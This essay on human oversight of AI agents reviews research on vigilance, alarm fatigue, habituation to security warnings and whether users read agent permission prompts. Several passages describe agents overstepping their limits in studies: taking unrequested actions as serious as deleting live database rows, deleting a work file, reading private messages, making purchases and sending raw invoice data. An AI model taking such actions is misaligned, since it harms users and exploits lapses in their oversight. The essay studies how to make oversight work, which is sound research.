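Moray and Inagaki's standard can be applied to an agent. Suppose 1 in 200 of its actions is wrong, and checking an action takes ten seconds. If a mistake takes 15 minutes to fix, such as a chat with the airline about an extra bag, then checks that catch every mistake save an average of 900/200 = 4.5 seconds per action. That is less time than the check takes, so it is sensible for a traveler to skip it. If a mistake takes ten hours to fix, such as a flight booked for the wrong day, the same check saves an average of 180 seconds per action and is well worth doing.

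In general, a check is worth making when

h × p × C > k,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, C is the cost of a mistake, k is the cost of the check, and h is the chance that the check catches the mistake. With a hit rate of one half, the ten-hour case still saves 90 seconds per action. The cheap mistake isn't worth checking for even with perfect eyesight.

So people who check less as an agent improves aren't necessarily making an error. As p falls, more and more checks stop paying for themselves. The trouble is that p is hard to learn from experience. With 1 action in 200 wrong, about 61 percent of users would see no mistake at all in their first 100 actions, even if they checked every one. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n actions without an error, one can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. This gives the length of clean record that a user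 would need before skipping the check:

| | Mistake costs 15 minutes | Mistake costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Saved per action by perfect checking, if 1 in 200 is wrong | 4.5 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Error rate at which a ten-second check breaks even | 1 in 90 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Actions without an error needed to justify skipping it | About 270 | About 10,800 |

A regular user might see an agent complete 270 actions without a mistake in a week or two. Hardly anyone will carefully check 10,800 actions of the kind where a mistake can waste ten hours. So a good personal record with the agent is almost never enough reason to stop checking for mistakes that serious, though it will feel like enough. The calculation also assumes that the user knows which actions carry this risk, which they can't tell from the clicks alone.

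Wickens uses a model in which operators are more likely to look at a part of the display the more it stands out, the more often they expect something to happen there and the more it matters, and less likely the more effort looking takes. After a long run without errors, users expect fewer errors from every action the agent takes, including a payment. They will then check the payment page less too, unless it stands out or they keep the cost of the payment in mind.

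### What this predicts for people using agents

None of these experiments involved a GUI agent, so they support predictions about direction more than size.

Users are likely to miss the most errors when they are doing something else at the same time. This prediction has the clearest experimental support, because the gap between the two groups in the gauge experiment vanished when participants had only the gauges to watch. People also normally do other things while current agents work. A traveler who answers email while the agent rebooks a flight should catch fewer errors than one who only watches, though the watcher's attention would also fade over a long session.

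Users will probably also check less when an agent is consistently good. If two agents have the same average error rate, users will probably miss more errors from the one that performs evenly than from the one with noticeable good and bad periods. A study could test this by giving people agents that make the same number of errors and varying only how the errors are spread out.

Finally, users will probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which reduces the benefit of a better agent. To illustrate with the two detection rates from the gauge experiment, suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions and its user catches 82 percent of them, so between three and four get through. If the developer then cuts the errors to 5 in 1,000 and the user, now used to a good agent, catches 33 percent, between three and four still get through. The user has had fewer errors to deal with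 and has spent less time checking, but if the errors that remain are serious, the fourfold improvement has made the agent little safer.

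## Why do people ignore frequent alarms and warnings?

Designers add prompts and alarms so that people don't have to watch everything. The traveler can answer email during the rebooking if the agent stops and asks whenever something may be wrong. But this works only if the traveler takes the questions seriously, and people often stop doing so when a system interrupts them a lot.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

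Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful, and a program checks each action and prompts the user if the action looks dangerous. The program flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 harmful actions and 99.5 of the 995 harmless ones, so the user gets 104 prompts, of which about 1 in 23 concerns a harmful action.

Most of the prompts are false alarms because there are 199 harmless actions for every harmful one. Catching more harmful actions barely lowers the share of false alarms, but flagging fewer harmless ones lowers it a lot.

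| Trigger | Harmful actions per 1,000 | Prompts | Share of prompts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 10% of the rest | 5 | 104 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, flags 10% of the rest | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of the rest | 5 | 14 | 31% |
| Catches 90%, flags 10% of the rest | 1 | 101 | 1% |

If the agent improves but the trigger doesn't, as in the last row, users get almost as many prompts as before, and hardly any of them matter.

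The prompts are still informative. In the original example, 1 in 200 actions is harmful overall, but the rate is 1 in 23 among actions that trigger a prompt and about 1 in 1,800 among those that don't. Users don't see these rates, however, and about 41 percent of them would find nothing harmful in their first 20 prompts, even if they checked every one carefully.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the trigger less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, including how false alarms affect the user's response to the next prompt. When a missed mistake can waste ten hours and a false alarm only ten seconds, counting only the lost time makes it seem sensible to ask far too often.

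### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. The traveler complies with a prompt by stopping to check the payment for problems, and relies on the agent by answering email when no prompt has appeared. By this definition, clicking "Approve" without reading is a failure to comply.

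It would make sense for false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. If an alarm never misses a fault, its user has no reason to check for faults while it is silent, however many false alarms it gives. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and reading it took some mental arithmetic. In half of the trials, the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group did this without help. The others had an aid that said "one" when it detected that the gauge had left its safe range. The aid was perfect for one of these groups and right in 48 of 80 trials for each of the other two. One imperfect aid made only false alarms and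 the other made only misses, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | Aid that gave false alarms | Aid that missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 32 of 72 alarms | None in 8 alarms |
| Missed failures | None in 40 failures | 32 of 40 failures |
| Average response time after a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| How often students went along with the aid's errors | 35% | 5% |

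Students took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm from a perfect aid. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, but false alarms made students about four times slower to respond. Students still responded to 93 percent of the true alarms from the aid that gave false ones, so they weren't ignoring it. They seem to have checked the gauge before pressing the key.

False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard a voice alert. But they steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that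 people come to distrust the whole system. They also suggest that the voice itself was distracting.

Each group had only about eight students. A green or red flash after every trial showed them whether they had been right, so they could learn how the aid behaved much faster than an agent's user could. More than half of the alarms were also true, compared with 4 percent of the prompts in the earlier example. The results are therefore more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. If an agent asks too often, its users could respond less readily to its questions and also feel less able to leave it unsupervised.

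### Too many alarms to answer

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The case became a standard example in guidance on alarms. But it is weak evidence that operators distrust alarms, because people who get too many alarms to read will miss important ones even if they believe them all.

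Operators at an Australian gas plant faced both problems. Explosions there in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry. That is about one every four minutes, slow enough for an operator to read each one. But during an earlier incident, the plant's owner, Esso, counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That is about 12 a minute, too many for anyone to assess even if they trusted the alarms.

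Industry guidance limits how many alarms one operator should get. The main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users that reached its fourth edition with EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, a US standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from all three, using the guide's previous edition:

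| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. About 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. By these targets, the Australian plant's normal load was two to three times too high. During the shift when alarms were counted, operators got about 120 every ten minutes.

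The steady-state target allows time for an operator to deal with each alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the readings recover. This number did not come from an experiment. Emerson, which sells control systems, says in its article *Alarm management by numbers* that the published targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees.

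Some experimental evidence supports treating speed as a separate problem. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. had people look for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of all alarms, with a new alarm appearing every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people detected targets, but the share of targets did not. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because targets were rare throughout this experiment.

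A single agent that stops at each prompt and waits for an answer can't flood its user in the same way, though someone running several agents at once could face a similar backlog. The numerical limits don't apply to agents either, because a prompt may take ten seconds to answer. HSE's principle that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response applies better. A prompt that users could always answer "yes" without looking doesn't meet that standard.

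### Air traffic controllers who didn't cry wolf

When most alarms need no action, people respond to later ones less often or more slowly. Hospital staff call this "alarm fatigue", and human-factors researchers often call it the "cry wolf" effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues cited health care as a field where false alarms are known to cause the effect, and they expected to find it among air traffic controllers too.

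Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens and colleagues analyzed radar data around 495 of these alerts to work out which were true and how controllers had responded. Overall, 45 percent were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly.

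This is strong counterevidence in one respect, because the controllers were doing their normal work and the alerts were about real aircraft. The share of false alarms was also almost the same as in Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, where 32 of 72 alarms (44 percent) were false and students became much slower. The share of false alarms therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The controllers probably did better because they already knew what was happening. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an account of the same project, describes this as desirable anticipation. A controller who is already following both aircraft can judge an alert at a glance, whereas the students had to do arithmetic. Controllers relied more on the alerting system, and complied less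 with it, when the two flight paths were hard to visualize.

The finding rests on data from only five facilities, so the study might have missed a modest difference between them. Alerts at those facilities were also right about half the time, and other air traffic systems do much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at US en-route centers were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so their figures can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered. In a West African system, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Controllers who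 respond well to alerts that are right half the time may not respond as well to alerts that are right far less often.

For GUI agents, the result suggests that a prompt works best when the user already knows what the agent is doing. The traveler can easily answer a question about a second checked bag if they have been following the booking. If the question comes while they are in the middle of an email, they have to work out what the agent has done since they last looked, and it is quicker to approve without checking.

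### Warnings on computers and phones

Computer warnings are the closest precedent for an agent's prompts, because many also stop work until the user makes a choice. Windows shows a prompt before a program makes certain changes to the system, and phones show one before an app uses the microphone. The people answering have no special training and want to get on with something else.

People quickly start paying less attention to a warning that repeats. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that. Researchers call this habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. In one theory, the brain compares new images with a stored model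 of what it has seen. It suppresses its response when they match and responds again when something has changed.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied habituation by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 Windows users on five consecutive workdays. Each day, the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, including antivirus messages and errors about a program's digital signature. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied in color, symbol or animation. The researchers also showed pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

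Brain activity fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of times people's eyes came to rest on an image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

Reduced attention matters most when a familiar warning's content changes. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which online participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession. When the text changed, only 14 percent noticed immediately. In another study, by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered how they had answered previous warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. A traveler who has approved many correct fares could also approve a wrong one.

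None of this shows that people act less safely in daily life, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told students not to install any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They claimed to have no connection with the store and warned that students who reviewed too many such apps might lose course credit.

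The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the apps with forbidden permissions, but by the end only 64 percent. The rate fell to 55 percent among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. All of them had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions beforehand, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the decline.

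Many people do heed computer warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, they clicked through a third in Firefox and about 70 percent in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, they also advised designers to limit how many warnings people see.

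People have good reason to take SSL warnings less seriously than malware warnings, because SSL warnings often appear when a legitimate site has set up its security certificate badly. That can't easily explain why Chrome users ignored SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, but the two browsers' warnings looked different, and their users may have differed too. These rates are also evidence that people don't inevitably click through every prompt, though users of coding agents approve nearly all of theirs.

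### Habituation or a reasonable discount

People can ignore a warning because they have seen it so often that they no longer notice it (habituation), or because they have learned that such warnings are usually false. Habituation would occur even if every earlier warning had been correct. Ignoring warnings that are usually false is a response to how often they were right, and may be reasonable. For example, a habituated traveler may look at the price in a payment prompt without noticing that it has doubled, while a traveler who has learned that these prompts are usually false alarms may read the price but expect it to be correct.

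The brain scans are the clearest evidence that habituation alone can reduce attention to warnings. Participants' attention declined even though they had no false alarms to learn from, since they were looking at pictures of warnings that they could neither heed nor ignore.

The phone experiment does not fully separate the two causes. The researchers had made sure the apps were safe, so a student who installed a forbidden one probably noticed no harm and may have concluded that the warnings could be ignored. Students may also have become bored with the task. But these explanations apply equally to both groups, which started at the same 87 percent and differed only in how the warnings looked. The final difference of 21 percentage points is therefore probably due to habituation. The group with changing warnings still fell by 11 points, which could be due to students learning to discount the warnings,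 boredom, or habituation that the changing designs did not prevent.

How much users can reasonably discount prompts depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds and catches half of the mistakes. If 1 prompt in 23 matters and a mistake takes 15 minutes to fix, reading saves about 20 seconds per prompt on average, twice the time it takes. Users who approve all 104 prompts unread are therefore discounting them too much, even though about 96 percent are false alarms. But if the agent improves until only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, reading saves about 4 seconds per prompt, and skipping it becomes sensible. If a mistake takes ten hours to fix, reading would still save more than two and a half minutes per prompt.

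A designer will choose the wrong remedy if they mistake users' reasonable distrust of unreliable prompts for habituation. Changing a prompt's appearance can bring back attention, but if 96 percent of the prompts are still false alarms, users will still have good reason to discount them. Those prompts need a better trigger. Cutting the rate of false flags from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the share of prompts that flag harmful actions to 31 percent. It would also reduce habituation, since users would get 14 prompts instead of 104. Dropping half of the prompts at random would reduce repetition too, but the same share of the remaining prompts would be false alarms, and half of the harmful actions that the trigger catches would go ahead without a prompt.

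A developer could find out why users ignore prompts by changing one thing at a time. If users approve fewer harmful actions when the prompts look different but are false just as often, habituation was part of the problem. If they approve fewer when a larger share of the prompts warn of real problems, but the number and appearance of prompts stay the same, they had been discounting the prompts because most were false.

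## Do people read what they approve when an agent asks?

Researchers can test whether people read an agent's prompts by including requests that people should refuse. Several did this in 2026 with people supervising real or simulated AI agents, and their results can be compared with the predictions from cockpits and browser warnings. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose prompts often show a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer what to do. Approving the wrong command can delete files or leak passwords.

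### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest test before it made Auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

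The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer let through. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
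| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so adding them as a second check after the reviewer would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If their catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

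Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Research on habituation and false alarms predicts this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Even if it did, people who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they would be more likely to have passed 50 prompts by the time of the swap. A cleaner test would assign each tester at random to see the dangerous command at, say, the fifth prompt or the sixtieth.

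The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so by the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, they had no reason to take ten seconds to read a command. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, though not necessarily about permissions. It is also unclear how well they could read shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of its chart, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), calls them developers.

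Anthropic also had a product at stake, and it published the 89 percent without the share of harmless commands that the reviewer blocked. The 89 percent means little on its own, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports the missing share for an earlier version of the reviewer. In a test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, that version blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, so it wasn't blocking indiscriminately.

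The March article reports worse results for the reviewer, which let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to Auto is "arguably a regression". The 52 actions included some that employees had refused, so people had already caught part of the set. The August test used obviously dangerous commands, which an automated reviewer may catch more easily than actions that are wrong only because the user didn't want them.

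Anthropic also found a gap between the modes in real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of Auto sessions. The users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

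The experiment is good evidence that people with little at stake miss most of the dangerous commands hidden among routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how often a developer would miss them on a company's live server.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts; in March, Anthropic gave the figure as 93 percent. Anthropic takes the 97 percent rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate can't show this, though it may well be true.

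If b is the base rate of prompts that deserve a refusal, and h and f are the user's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the approval rate is

1 − hb − f(1 − b).

If 3 prompts in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfect reader approves 97 percent. If only 1 in 200 does, a perfect reader approves 99.5 percent, half a percentage point less than someone who approves everything unread and catches no harmful actions. In that case, users who refuse 3 percent would be refusing more than a perfect reader does. The approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse the right prompts, but the swapped command in Anthropic's experiment did.

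Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude shows them for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts, so they are willing to say no. Some of this gap would exist even if users read both with equal care, because plans probably deserve rejection much more often than commands do. A harmless plan can still be the wrong way to do the job, and users often reject a plan just to ask for changes.

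Users' settings are more revealing. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow whole programming languages such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. About half of active users have given Claude nearly blanket permission if the percentages cover everyone, or about a quarter if they cover only users with rules.

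Sixty-two percent of users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The habit seems to grow with experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

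Someone who turns prompts off has decided that answering them isn't worth the time, at least for the work at hand. That may be reasonable in an isolated environment where mistakes are easy to undo. But the 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. The most permissive users see few or none, so the share of actions that run without anyone reading them is higher than that rate suggests.

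Turning prompts off has contributed to reported problems with agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, lists 290 reports of problems and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking ("YOLO mode"). In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, a prompt appeared but showed only a command, not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, and a user who reads the whole prompt still can't see what that code does.

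Someone who approves a harmful action may still have read the prompt carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt's contents matter. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, 6 of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals of supplier invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name sounds harmless, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows.

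Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests, but took a median of 16 seconds over each decision, which suggests they weren't just clicking by reflex. Another 20 also saw the user's original instruction, the history of the file and a sentence on what the action would lead to. They approved 24 percent of the unsafe requests and took twice as long. The groups were small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that many people approved unsafe requests because they lacked information, not because they were careless.

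### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

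These answers are self-reported, and the respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people become less careful than admit it. Still, by their own account, many respondents check selectively. About 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. Someone who does this could skim hundreds of harmless requests, approve nearly all of them, and still stop the few that matter.

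The testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly failed to look harder at the one dangerous command, even though it was meant to be obvious. One reason may be that people have to notice that a command is a deletion before they can look harder at it. When a prompt looks like the last 40, the word that should make them more careful is in text they have stopped reading.

The interviewees also described pressures that a study in a test environment leaves out. One who had three hours to deliver a piece of work read nothing and shipped it once a test passed. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Software that learned from these clicks which actions to allow automatically could permanently allow actions that a tired user had approved out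 of habit.

Another survey found that developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

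Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with more care either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. This fits the earlier finding that warnings about automation bias do little to prevent omission errors. Some other difference between the groups could still explain the gap, and learning about an incident is unlikely to make people careless.

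### Approving an assistant's everyday actions

Most people who book flights with a GUI agent will never see a shell command. The closest study to their situation is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that followed a script for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant did not operate a real screen, and nobody's money or data was at risk, but its requests were in plain language, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35".

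The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participant's tasks, and the other seven were overreach. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 overreach actions they saw, or 40 percent, and denied about 6 percent of the necessary ones. On average, each person spent a total of 142 seconds deciding, or about 8 seconds per action.

| Overreach action | Approved, out of 34 people |
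|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 |

Most people probably thought the phone call was helpful. Without that case, the approval rate falls to 66 of 204, or 32 percent. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, so some of these approvals may not be mistakes. For example, a traveler who sees an offer of insurance may decide to buy it. A third of the group let an assistant permanently delete a work document they hadn't asked it to touch, which is harder to explain.

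Another 44 people worked with an automated reviewer. It allowed 8 actions without asking and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant. These participants approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions, or 46 percent.

The remaining 35 people wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act. Although they had no task to hurry through when they set these rules, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60 percent) went ahead, a higher share than in the other groups. The difference from the group that approved each action is statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the automated reviewer is less certain.

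Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore saw prompts for 199 of the overreach actions, and approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The 67 percent approval rate at the prompts is high partly because of who saw them. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never", so those who got the prompt were more tolerant on average. This can't explain the overall result, because the 60 percent already counts every action that a "never" rule blocked. The overall result also doesn't seem to come from how Yan filled the groups. More than half of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended. Among people assigned at random, the rule writers did even worse compared with the group that approved each action, although only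 16 rule writers remained.

Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk. The study can't test this, but participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including the group whose assistant overreached most. Rule writers also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, every participant answered questions about what an assistant should be free to do. The rule writers later got prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw a specific case.

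### Why people blocked 60 percent in one study and 14 percent in the other

Yan's participants blocked about 60 percent of the overreach when they had to decide on every action, while Anthropic's testers caught 14 percent of the dangerous commands. An obvious explanation is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones.

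Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, shows how much difference this could make. In the model, each request seems more or less suspicious to a person, who refuses it if the suspicion exceeds a certain threshold. The levels of suspicion for harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves measures how well the person can tell the two kinds apart. A lower threshold means the person refuses more readily.

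Yan's participants refused 6 percent of the necessary actions and 60 percent of the overreach, which puts the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart. Suppose that people keep the same ability to tell requests apart, but raise their threshold because almost every request turns out to be fine:

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| 6% | 60% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 1% | 30% |
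| 0.2% | 14% |

Testers as perceptive as Yan's participants would therefore have caught only 14 percent if they refused about 1 harmless command in 500. If they refused 3 percent, as Claude Code's users do overall, they should have caught nearly half, and the actual result would mean that they couldn't recognize the danger or weren't reading. Anthropic didn't publish how often its testers refused harmless commands, so either explanation is possible. The calculation is also rough because it combines different people and very different actions.

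Yan's other groups count against the simplest version of this explanation:

| Group | Prompts per person | Share that were overreach | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| Wrote rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |
| Had an automated reviewer | 10 | 70% | 46% |

The group with the reviewer approved slightly more overreach than the people who had to decide on everything. If people became more suspicious as bad requests became more common, this group should have approved the smallest share, especially since its members knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. Rarity may have a large effect when 1 prompt in 50 is harmful and very little when more than a third are, but these data cover only the second case.

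Long sessions can't explain most of the gap either. Even when the dangerous command appeared early, testers caught it only about 17 percent of the time. The rate later fell to 5 percent, a large proportional drop, but this accounts for only a few of the 46 percentage points between the studies.

Hossain and colleagues provide a third point of comparison, with the volunteers who saw ordinary prompts:

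| | Anthropic | Yan, each action | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 unpaid volunteers |
| Main job | A coding task | Deciding on requests | Deciding on requests |
| Harmful or unwanted requests | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What the prompt showed | A shell command | A plain sentence | A short description |
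| Harmful or unwanted requests stopped | 14% | 60% | 45% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not published | 6% | 8% |

Having other work to do may matter as much as rarity. Anthropic's testers had code to work on, while the other participants only had to judge requests. In the gauge experiment, having other tasks made people miss failures.

Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about whether an assistant should buy extras, post publicly or read private messages on its own. These questions showed them fairly clearly what to look out for, whereas Anthropic kept the purpose of its study from the testers. Yan's participants also had plainly worded requests that anyone could understand, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". The testers' only advantage should have been the severity of the requests they saw, because a clearly dangerous command is a better reason to refuse than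 $12 of travel insurance, if the reader can tell what the command does.

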